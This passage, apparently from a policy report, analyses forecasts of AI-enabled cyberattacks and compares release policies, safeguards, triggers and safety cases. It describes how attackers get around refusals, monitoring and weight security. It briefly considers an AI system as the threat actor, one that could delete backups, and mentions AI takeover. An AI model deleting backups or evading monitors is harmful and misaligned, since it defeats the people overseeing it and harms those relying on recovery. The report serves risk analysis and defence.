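Halstead and Righetti find the baseline totals in the table implausible. The historical record suggests damage of about $1 billion a year, and the respondents' totals are at least ten times higher. Smaller attacks are unlikely to account for the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the largest few should cause most of the damage.

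The format of the question may be partly responsible. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the team used these to calculate an expected loss, which respondents could then correct. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If a typical loss in that range is $5 trillion, this answer contributes $5 billion, or half of the superforecasters' $10 billion total. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Losses in this range are also far above $150 billion, which Halstead and Righetti consider the most damage a worm could plausibly cause.

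The increases are probably more reliable than the totals, because someone who overestimates the damage in both scenarios by the same proportion still gives the right ratio. But a developer deciding what to spend on a safeguard needs a dollar amount. The survey totals imply extra damage of $52 billion a year according to the median expert and $23 billion according to the median superforecaster, while the risk model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. A safeguard that removed all the extra risk for $15 billion a year would be worth the money under either survey figure, but not under the model's. Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the lower estimates, which also fit the historical record better.

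### Which attackers the risk comes from

Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement about the size of the risk, meaning that the groups' results from the model usually fall within a factor of ten of each other. Some of this agreement results from the study's design, because the team did not ask respondents about damage per attack and applied its own range to everyone.

There was much less agreement about who would attack. The next table shows the product of the published medians for each group of attackers. The first figure in each cell is the baseline chance of a data-damaging worm from that group within a year. The second is the chance if AI removed every technical obstacle, which is the group's willingness to attack. The figures are rough because a product of medians may not match anyone's actual view, and the expert column reflects only four people.

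| Attackers | Halstead and Righetti's own estimates | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% → 99% | 0% → 90% | 0% → 99% |
| Professionals working alone | under 0.1% → 85% | 0% → 85% | under 0.1% → 99% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal gangs | 0.1% → 4% | under 0.1% → 60% | 11% → 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% → 4% | 8% → 57% | 12% → 18% |
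| The most capable states | 3% → 3% | 32% → 35% | 5% → 5% |

The experts attribute most of the baseline risk to the most capable states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to gangs and middle-ranking states. On all of these estimates, AI adds little to the danger from the most capable states, because they can already make such worms. In all three columns, AI could add a great deal to the danger from people working alone.

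The largest disagreement is about whether gangs would attack. Halstead and Righetti think gangs would hold back to avoid arrest, while the median superforecaster is 90% sure that at least one would attack. If an attack costs $10 billion, preventing AI from helping gangs is worth at most $0.4 billion a year on the first view and $7.9 billion on the second.

These differences affect which safeguards to choose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may be enough to stop most people who work alone. A gang of ten professionals has months to look for a way around the refusals, or could try to steal the model's weights, so a developer who agrees with the superforecasters should also spend heavily on security. Neither measure helps much against a state that can already write its own exploits. Getting users to install software updates faster would help against every group, so it seems a good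 choice for someone who can't decide between the columns.

### Three ways to release a model

The first wave of the survey also compared three release policies for a model that can write elite exploits:

- **Open release:** anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
- **Restricted access:** users reach the model only through the developer's systems. It refuses dangerous requests, and the developer's security can stop most individual hackers from stealing the weights.
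- **Defenders first:** four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get the unrestricted model, while the public gets the restricted version. After four months, anyone can download the model without safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that the second and third policies would reduce the risk compared with open release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected hardly any effect.

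One reason is that the policies affect defenders too. Software companies can use the same AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Open release helps both sides, restricted access hampers both, and the head start is meant to help only defenders. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to favour attackers for the first few weeks or months, because AI can speed up writing a fix more easily than it can get millions of users to install it. Later the advantage may shift to defenders, as companies replace old software with versions checked with AI. Halstead and Righetti found no way to settle the long-term net effect, so respondents could reasonably disagree about it.

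Respondents also had different attackers in mind. Most thought that restricted access would mainly stop people with little skill. The survey's description supports this view, since it specified safeguards that five testers could not defeat in a week but ten could defeat in two months. A criminal gang can manage roughly that amount of skilled work. Several respondents worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights and sell exploits to everyone else, in which case the safeguards would not stop less skilled attackers either.

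Several respondents objected that a four-month head start was too short for defenders with so much software to check, and some argued that the open release at the end would cancel much of the benefit.

The survey probably overstated how well restricted access works. When judging that policy, respondents had to assume that downloadable models had not improved since August 2024. But Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that such models are only about six months behind the best ones, so attackers who were refused could wait for an unprotected model of similar ability.

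### The overtaken forecasts

The survey's median dates for meeting Halstead and Righetti's condition were 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters. They now consider those dates conservative because of Claude Mythos. A later chapter of their study gives 2032 and 2030, but the one-year difference hardly matters now.

When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. None of the exploits Anthropic has described meets every part of the definition of elite. They also came from expert teams with large computing budgets, whereas the condition concerns moderately skilled people working alone. Still, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would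 meet the condition.

Similarly, in biology, the median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then found that existing models had already done so.

Respondents to the worm study got the dates wrong, but their estimates of how much the risk would rise *if* AI passed the bottleneck can still be useful when that happens years early. A single question about the risk from worms in 2026 would have combined the judgements about timing and risk, so correcting one would have meant asking everyone again. The conditional estimates will also go out of date, though, because defenders now have better AI than the survey's baseline assumed. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, much as in the third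 policy, and later released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public.

### How long to count the damage

A developer setting a capability threshold for misuse also has to decide how far ahead to count the damage its model could do. Halstead and Righetti recommend 6–12 months. They argue that after that, attackers will be able to use someone else's unprotected model, so the first developer's safeguards will no longer prevent much damage.

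Falling costs strengthen the argument. Each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of two to six, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model with the same ability by a factor of 3 to 17 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost between $6 million and $31 million next year, which many more developers could afford. Some of their models will also use too little computing power for current rules to apply.

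Suppose a model without safeguards would add $5 billion a year to the damage from worms, and an equally capable model, also without safeguards, will appear in six months. Perfect safeguards on the first model would then prevent at most $2.5 billion of damage. A developer that counted ten years of damage would credit them with preventing $50 billion and might accept far too high a cost.

But the argument can become self-fulfilling if every developer uses it, because each can point to the others' future releases as a reason to do less. Delay may also be worth more than the damage it prevents directly, since defenders can use the time to fix flaws permanently. A developer that protects each new model can keep attackers about six months behind for years. Calculating the benefit separately for each model may miss this. The 6–12 month figure should also change if the gap between protected and unprotected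 models changes. If the gap in the example shrank to three months, the safeguards would prevent at most $1.25 billion in damage.

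## Choosing safety measures that hold up under several forecasts

Planners can't put off every decision until experts agree on how far ahead to count the damage, or on when a dangerous capability will arrive. Often they don't need that agreement, because people with very different forecasts can prefer the same measure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how planners who insist on a forecast first either never agree on one, or settle on one and see their plan fail when events turn out differently.

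### Matching measures to risk factors

Each safety measure mainly reduces one of the four factors that make up the expected damage from misuse. Most of the measures below come from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

| Factor | Measures | How they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Limiting a dangerous model to vetted users, securing its weights | Attackers steal the weights or use another developer's model |
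| Attempts per actor | Monitoring use and suspending suspicious accounts | Attackers open new accounts or split a task into harmless-looking requests |
| Chance of success | Training the model to refuse, giving defenders a head start | Attackers find a way around the refusals, or users install fixes too late |
| Damage per success | Social resilience, such as tested backups and practised recovery | The damage is irreversible |

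DeepMind's researchers would also like to remove dangerous capabilities from a model entirely, but they say this has been hard to achieve and might prevent too many legitimate uses.

In the hospital example, a model that raised the chance of spreading through a network to 0.5 increased yearly damage by $56 million, from $14 million to $70 million. If user checks, monitoring and refusals each stop half of the misuse that gets past the previous control, an eighth of the added damage remains, and the total is $21 million. But if half of the groups switch to an equally capable model that they can download, these controls don't affect those groups, and the total is $45.5 million. Backups that halve the cost of each successful attack would halve either total.

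User checks, monitoring and refusals work only while developers control access to the capability. Backups work regardless of which AI model attackers use, or whether they use one at all. A planner who doesn't know how long developers will keep that control therefore has a good reason to spend something on measures that reduce the damage from attacks, such as backups.

The same approach works when the AI system is the threat actor. Training can reduce how often the system attempts harm, monitoring can stop some attempts, and tight limits on its permissions can reduce the damage from the rest.

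### One table, two forecasts

Suppose a dangerous capability may arrive either early, before defenders are ready, or late. The planner can deploy every safeguard now, wait until the capability appears, or build and test the safeguards now but deploy them only on an agreed signal. These invented figures give the total loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the safeguards and the damage that still occurs.

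| Option | Loss if early | Loss if late |
|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 5 | 4 |
| Wait | 20 | 1 |
| Prepare now, deploy on a signal | 7 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected losses are:

Act: 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p

Wait: 20p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 19p

Prepare: 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p

Preparing is better than waiting when 2 + 5p is less than 1 + 19p, so when *p*, the chance of early arrival, is above 1/14, or about 7%. It is better than acting fully when 2 + 5p is less than 4 + p, so when *p* is below 50%. An expert who gives early arrival a 10% chance expects to lose $2.5 billion by preparing, $2.9 billion by waiting and $4.1 billion by acting fully. For an expert at 45%, the figures are $4.25 billion, $9.55 billion and $4.45 billion. Preparing has the lowest expected loss under both forecasts, so both experts should choose it.

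Experts whose estimates fall outside the range don't lose much by agreeing to prepare. At 5%, waiting would be better than preparing by only $0.3 billion, and at 60%, acting fully would be better than preparing by $0.4 billion.

The experts' agreement depends heavily on the $7 billion loss from preparing if the capability arrives early. Suppose this loss is the $5 billion that acting fully would cost, plus $1 billion for each month between the capability's arrival and the deployment of the safeguards. The $7 billion figure then assumes a two-month delay. With a seven-month delay, the loss would be $12 billion, and preparing would be the best choice only if the probability of early arrival were between about 11% and 22%. The expert at 10% would then wait, and the one at 45% would act fully. With a delay of more than ten months, preparing would not be the best choice at any probability.

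Experts who can't agree on the date may therefore do better to run a drill to measure how fast they can deploy the safeguards.

The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, whatever the planner does. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision maker can't learn from a forecast of a 20% chance whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how their predicted dates would change under a different investment policy.

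### Minimizing regret

A planner with no probabilities at all can compare regrets. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the future that actually arrived:

regret = loss from the option − smallest loss available in that future

The smallest loss is 5 if the capability arrives early and 1 if it arrives late.

| Option | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
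|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Prepare now, deploy on a signal | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the planner chooses to prepare, because that option has the smallest maximum regret. A more pessimistic rule picks the option with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 5, 20 and 7, so the planner would act fully now and spend $3 billion more than necessary if the capability came late. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes decisions made under the pessimistic rule as often too conservative.

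Planners can use regret and probabilities together. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 climate-economic models from published work. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model, but keeps the models separate and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. That policy cuts emissions faster. An analyst with two or three rival accounts of AI could do the same, rather than average them into a view that nobody holds.

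A serious weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each future is, so whoever chooses the scenarios can determine the result by including an improbable one. For example, someone might add a future in which the capability arrives next month, with losses of $30 billion from acting fully, $50 billion from waiting and $45 billion from preparing. The largest regret from preparing then rises to $15 billion, and the planner has to act fully, even if the new future has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. At that probability, the extra loss from preparing in the new future adds only $15 million to its expected loss.

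An extra option can have the same effect. Suppose a company offers a defence designed around today's models, with a loss of 2 if the capability arrives early and 15 if it arrives late, when models have changed. Neither the 10% expert nor the 45% expert would buy it. But it lowers the smallest loss in the early future to 2, which raises the regret there to 3 for acting fully and 5 for preparing. A planner who follows the rule would switch from preparing to acting fully because of an option she has rejected.

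### Testing plans against many futures

Most real decisions involve more than two futures. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for such problems. They start from a proposed plan and look for the conditions in which it fails, so nobody has to agree on a forecast first:

1. The people affected by the decision list their goals, the options and what they are unsure about.
2. A computer model simulates each option in hundreds or thousands of futures.
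3. Analysts look for what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, compare the costs and test it again.

In an early application, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology in 1,611 simulated futures. When climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, taxes alone did best, but only slightly better than a combination of taxes and subsidies. The combination did best in the other cases. People who disagreed about the climate could see which beliefs would justify which policy.

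Mengesha wants AI developers to test their frontier safety policies in this way. He finds that the policies control a single company's releases well but adapt poorly to shocks from outside the company, such as a cyberattack that also disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* also recommends the method, but its author had not yet seen anyone use this kind of computer modelling in AI governance.

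Counting the simulated futures in which an option does best implicitly treats each future as equally likely. If a simulation contains 950 futures with late arrival and 50 with early arrival, then with the losses in the table, waiting is the best option in 95% of them. Using that figure as a reason to wait assumes a 5% chance of early arrival, although the figure only reflects how the analyst drew the sample.

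It is safer to count the futures in which each option's regret stays within a limit. If the limit is $2 billion, preparing stays within it in all 1,000 futures. But someone has to choose the limit, and at $1 billion preparing does no better than waiting.

The method also depends on the quality of the model. RAND's researchers could require theirs to reproduce 50 years of economic history, but nobody has a model of AI development with a comparable record. For now, the method seems more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for ranking plans.

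### Adaptive pathways

Preparing a measure now and deploying it on a signal is a simple adaptive pathway. In a longer pathway, planners map out a series of measures and decide in advance which should follow when the current measure is no longer enough. They call that moment a tipping point, and the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit describes it in terms of how much change a plan or structure can accept.

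The hospital could start with disconnected backups, then divide its network, and then train staff to run the wards on paper in case both measures fail. The tipping point for each step is a level of AI capability, so managers can share a plan whether they expect that level in 2026 or 2031.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety measures should depend on what AI can do and whether that changes the balance between attackers and defenders. They suggest that help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, while investment in innovation should continue regardless of the forecasts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that policymakers need the capacity and resources to act early and then expand what they have started.

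The approach assumes that people will see the signal in time and act on it. Slow steps, such as dividing the network, have to start well before the tipping point, so the hospital still needs a forecast, but only a short-term one. The people who would pay for the next step also have a reason to argue that the signal is unclear.

Adaptive pathways also assume that later options stay open. A developer that restricts access to a model can release the weights later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to start with restricted access when experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, as long as the delay doesn't do too much harm.

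### The precautionary principle

According to the precautionary principle, people may act against a serious harm before they have firm evidence that it will happen. DeepMind's researchers apply it to some risks, but for most they prefer to release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then tighten the safeguards. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite US airlines, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

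Responding to problems only after they appear is too late if the first one could significantly harm humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. DeepMind's researchers accept the need for precaution against such harms, but acknowledge an "evidence dilemma": measures based on little evidence are more likely to be useless or counterproductive.

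Precaution is easiest to defend when restraint is safe, but restraint is often risky because withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. Someone can also use worst-case reasoning to argue against adopting safeguards now, by adding a forecast in which they delay a medicine worth $30 billion.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest requiring a stronger justification for a precautionary restriction if a less restrictive measure could address the same risk, if the burden falls on companies that didn't cause the harm themselves, or if the government bypasses its normal procedures. People who disagree about the risk can still use these tests to compare two measures, although the tests don't set an acceptable level of risk.

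### DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind favoured measures that it could put in place quickly because forecasts varied so widely. In its 2025 approach, the company considers it plausible that an AI system will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030, but doesn't rely on a particular probability. It cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts contradicted each other and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

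They conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, one it could put into practice whenever powerful AI arrives. They therefore focus on measures that fit how companies already train and run models. One is to use AI to help people judge work too complex for them to check alone. Another is to have a cheap monitor read everything a model produces and pass suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive one. In the loss table, measures like these reduce the loss from preparing if the capability arrives early.

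The approach has a bigger downside if powerful AI arrives late, because it leaves out research that could take many years but might give stronger guarantees, such as using formal mathematical methods to verify how an AI system behaves. If powerful AI takes until 2045, tools designed for the models of 2025 may look like a poor use of the time. DeepMind's researchers reply that a leading developer's main plan should cover the case where powerful AI arrives soon, and that longer-term research deserves funding too. That is reasonable for one company, but if every developer reasons the same way, someone else will have to fund the longer-term research.

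The approach also assumes continuity, meaning that AI capability will not jump far ahead without a similar jump in computing power or research effort. This lets DeepMind's researchers postpone work on more speculative dangers, because they expect to notice those dangers before they arrive. But they also think AI may speed up AI research, which could fit a gradual series of improvements into a few months. If Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, a given warning leaves about half as much time to respond.

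DeepMind proposes using AI to speed up safety research too. This would preserve the warning time only if safety research accelerated as much as other AI research, which its researchers say is hard to predict.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad range of defences and consider resilience the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on controlling the models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case when many approaches to AI risk focused on finding dangerous capabilities and limiting access to them.

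In their essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that efforts to keep a dangerous AI capability from most people will work for a few months at most. Limits on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls.

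Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, where worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with better updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, so they remain useful if the AI forecasts turn out to be wrong.

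This history is good evidence about frequent attacks that most victims survive, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because defenders learned from their losses. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they don't expect the transition to advanced AI to be smooth either. Their examples also concern human attackers, and backups give less protection against an AI system that has permission to delete them.

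Resilience is also hard to fund, because a few organisations pay for benefits that many others share. An improvement to common software might cost its maker $10 million and save 1,000 hospitals $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. But no single hospital would pay for the work, and the maker may gain nothing from it. Mengesha expects developers to underinvest in resilience for this reason.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many local organisations to work together, which the American government does badly. They would rather improve normal policymaking than rely on emergency powers. That is a good approach if there are years to make the improvements, but if the timeline is short, planners have to work with the institutions they have.

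Much of the dispute over whether to favour resilience or restrictions depends on how many years of damage one counts. Suppose that, without either measure, attacks would cause $12 billion of damage a year, starting now. Access limits would delay the attacks by six months, while a resilience programme would take a year to build and then halve the damage. The table gives total damage in billions of dollars.

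| Measures | Over one year | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| Access limits | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Resilience | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Both | 6 | 12 | 30 |

Over one year, only the access limits help, but over five years resilience prevents four times as much damage. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They and the supporters of restrictions could therefore agree to do both, starting the resilience programme at once so as not to waste the six months.

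Two RAND papers apply similar reasoning to national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win a race or restrict progress. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also puts resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

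### The case for slowing or pausing

Some people think no available measure would be adequate if superintelligence arrives soon. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that he had not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. He argues that a good plan must not assume more time than that, but must also work if superintelligence takes longer.

The AI Futures Project, which moved its dates forward again after METR's study, wants AI companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced models. It would prefer an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

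If they are right, the losses in the early column of the table are about equally severe. If all three were 100, the planner would do best to wait however likely early arrival is, because no option reduces the loss in the early future and waiting has the smallest loss in the late one. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is absurd because the table has no option that makes early arrival less likely.

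A pause could be that option. If it costs $10 billion and halves the chance of early arrival, it is worthwhile when the chance without a pause is above about 20%. The expert who puts that chance at 45% would therefore support it, and the one who puts it at 10% would not. If the loss from early arrival were $1,000 billion instead of $100 billion, the pause would be worthwhile above 2%, and both experts would support it.

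The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is, and people disagree about how large a loss to assign to human extinction. A high enough figure could justify almost any pause at almost any probability of extinction. Supporters can fairly reply that the risk isn't remote, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But this reply depends on a disputed forecast, and even someone who accepts the date may not expect a catastrophe to follow.

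A pause would delay AI's benefits, including better tools for defenders, and it might not work. DeepMind's researchers warn that restraint by some developers may accomplish little if a careless one races ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments would need ever more control over models and research to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and they ask supporters of such controls where they would stop. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which players who want to cooperate stop investing when they don't know where the threshold for disaster is. AI developers who disagree about the danger are in a similar position.

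The AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint pause partly addresses the worry about careless rivals, provided that companies and governments can check that the others have stopped. Kapoor and colleagues, who criticize relying mainly on slowing AI to keep society safe, agree that a slowdown can provide valuable time. The value of that time depends on what people do with it, because a six-month pause followed by the same plan would only delay the danger by six months.

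People who disagree about pausing now might still agree to prepare for a pause. They could work out how to detect large training runs, which companies and countries would have to take part, and what would have to be true before development resumed. Preparing would cost much less than pausing, and it would shorten the delay if a pause became necessary. If the shortest forecasts are right, though, there may not be time to prepare before a pause is needed.

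## Setting triggers and revising the plan

A developer that has prepared safeguards, or even a pause, still has to decide when to use them. If it puts off that decision until a dangerous model exists, the people who want to release the model will argue that the evidence is unclear, and they may be right. Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets people settle what counts as enough evidence before they know which side the answer will favour.

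### If-then commitments

Most frontier safety policies rely on if-then commitments. If a test shows that a model has a certain ability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, gives a common example in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. If a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the developer needs strong assurance that the model will refuse, and that nobody can steal its weights and train the refusals away. If the safeguards aren't ready, development stops until they are.

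Painter argues that much of the debate about AI policy depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that if-then commitments avoid that question. People who think dangerous abilities are decades away can sign because they do not expect the safeguards to be needed until then, while people who expect those abilities next year get a promise of action. Painter has also seen the commitments lead companies to hire more security staff, once managers realise that weak security could delay their next model.

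Some of the disagreement about dates remains. A sceptic still has to pay for the tests, and the right time to start building a safeguard depends on how fast capability is growing. The signatories also have to agree on which safeguards would be enough, and many experts consider that an open question.

The threat model supplies most of what a commitment needs. In the hospital example, the bottleneck is spreading through the network, so the developer should test how often moderately skilled attackers using its model reach the backup server of a test network. The commitment should also state the score that counts as dangerous, the dates of the tests, the safeguards and who decides. It needs a fallback in case the safeguards are late. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, includes one. A developer halts further development of its most advanced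 models if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting its tests, that its security matches the model's abilities.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer can set a threshold for what the model can do (a capability threshold) or for the harm that may result (a risk threshold). *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of that harm.

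The developer in the hospital example had a risk threshold. It would hold the model back if expected damage could exceed $50 million a year. With the other steps unchanged, expected damage is $140 million times the chance of spreading, so it reaches $50 million when that chance is about 0.36. The developer can therefore use 36 successes in 100 attempts as its capability threshold.

The capability threshold is useful because the developer can test whether a model has reached it. Nobody can measure expected damage directly, and a company that estimates its own risk has a reason to estimate low.

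The risk threshold has the advantage of applying to the harm itself. If the number of attacks rose from 200 to 600 a year, damage would reach $50 million at a chance of spreading of only 0.12. The capability threshold of 0.36 would then be three times too high, even though the model had not changed. Murray and colleagues add that two abilities can look tolerable separately but be dangerous together. A model that raised the chance of spreading to 0.3 would stay below the capability threshold. But if it also raised the chances of getting in and of locking the files to their highest plausible values, 0.46 and 0.6, expected damage would be $83 million.

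Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions, with an average rating of 1.22. A strict rule against releasing any model above the threshold received an average of exactly 0, mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable.

A sensible compromise is to derive a capability threshold from the risk threshold, test against the capability threshold, and recalculate it whenever another part of the threat model changes. The experts moderately supported this (0.56), but those from private companies were neutral.

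### Working out the lead time

Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and the developer tests every three months. In the worst case, the model passes the trigger the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and needs six more months to build the safeguard, so the trigger has to sit nine months ahead of the danger:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−(T + B)/D)

Here *T* is the time between tests, *B* is the time needed to build the safeguard, and *D* is the indicator's doubling time. If the indicator is the model's time horizon and the dangerous level is 40 hours, the recent range of doubling times gives these triggers:

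| Doubling time | Doublings in nine months | Trigger as a share of the dangerous level | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.25 | 21% | 8.4 hours |
| 7 months | 1.29 | 41% | 16.4 hours |

People who disagree about the doubling time can compare the costs of being wrong. If the developer sets the trigger at 8.4 hours and growth turns out to be slow, the safeguard will be ready 6.7 to 9.7 months early, depending on the test dates. If it sets the trigger at 16.4 hours and growth turns out to be fast, the safeguard could be up to 3.9 months late. If an idle safeguard costs $10 million a month and a month without protection costs $100 million, the lower trigger is safer, because the first mistake would cost about $67 million to $97 million and the second up to $390 million.

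The developer can also shorten the nine months. Testing every month instead of every three would raise the triggers to 11.9 and 20 hours. Building most of the safeguard in advance, leaving only one month of work, would raise them to 20 and 26.9 hours. Building in advance helps more than testing more often, and it also reduces the effect of the disagreement about doubling times.

These triggers depend on an accurate test, but METR's time horizon estimates have wide margins of error. If the true time horizon could be twice the measured one, the developer should halve the triggers, to 4.2 and 8.2 hours.

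They also assume smooth growth, but AI models arrive one at a time and sometimes make large jumps, as Claude Mythos did in writing Firefox exploits. A trigger at 21% of Mythos's score would have given no warning, because Claude Opus 4.6 was far below that level and Mythos far above it. For this reason, METR's template requires developers to forecast a model's abilities before a larger training run. They must convince a third party that the run won't take the model past a threshold for which they have no safeguards.

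### When the tests are ambiguous

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly protect against chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that they were needed. The safeguards include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

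Easy tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would pass a test. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous only to 24%, while a fail lowers it to about 1%. If temporary safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $200 million of damage from a dangerous model, they are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10%. The developer should therefore apply them after a pass, even though the model is probably harmless.

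A commitment should therefore state what happens when nobody is sure whether a model has a dangerous ability. In METR's template, the developer must add the safeguards unless it has reasonably strong evidence that the model *lacks* that ability.

OpenAI followed a similar rule in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its policy. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the critical level. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, some of that work would have continued without the stricter controls until then.

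Precaution has drawbacks even when it proves right. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also expects its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Anthropic also found it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act because of its own uncertainty.

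### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

Once a trigger has gone off and the safeguards are in place, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can rest on the claim that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

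Developers have relied mostly on the first claim, but it is getting harder to defend. Painter describes a METR test of how well models do AI research, using tasks that take human experts eight hours. Models already did about as well as experts do in their first two hours, so he expects developers to need other arguments.

The threat model tells the developer what it has to prove. In the hospital example, where the unprotected model would raise expected damage from $14 million to $70 million a year, the safety case might run as follows:

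1. The scenarios cover the main ways in which the model could add to the damage.
2. User checks, monitoring and refusals each stop half of the misuse that reaches them.
3. Expected damage is therefore $21 million, which is below the $50 million limit.

A reviewer can then see what happens if part of the argument is wrong. Expected damage is $42 million if a single trick defeats two of the three controls, and $45.5 million if half of the groups switch to a downloadable model. The case still holds if either happens alone, but not if both do, which would bring expected damage to $56 million. The developer should therefore look for evidence on whether one trick could defeat several controls.

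Murray and colleagues see risk models as evidence for step 1, since these models can help show that the developer has identified and estimated the main hazards. They also point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in every claim that supports it. If a case depends on ten independent claims that are each 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely.

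### How companies' policies measure up

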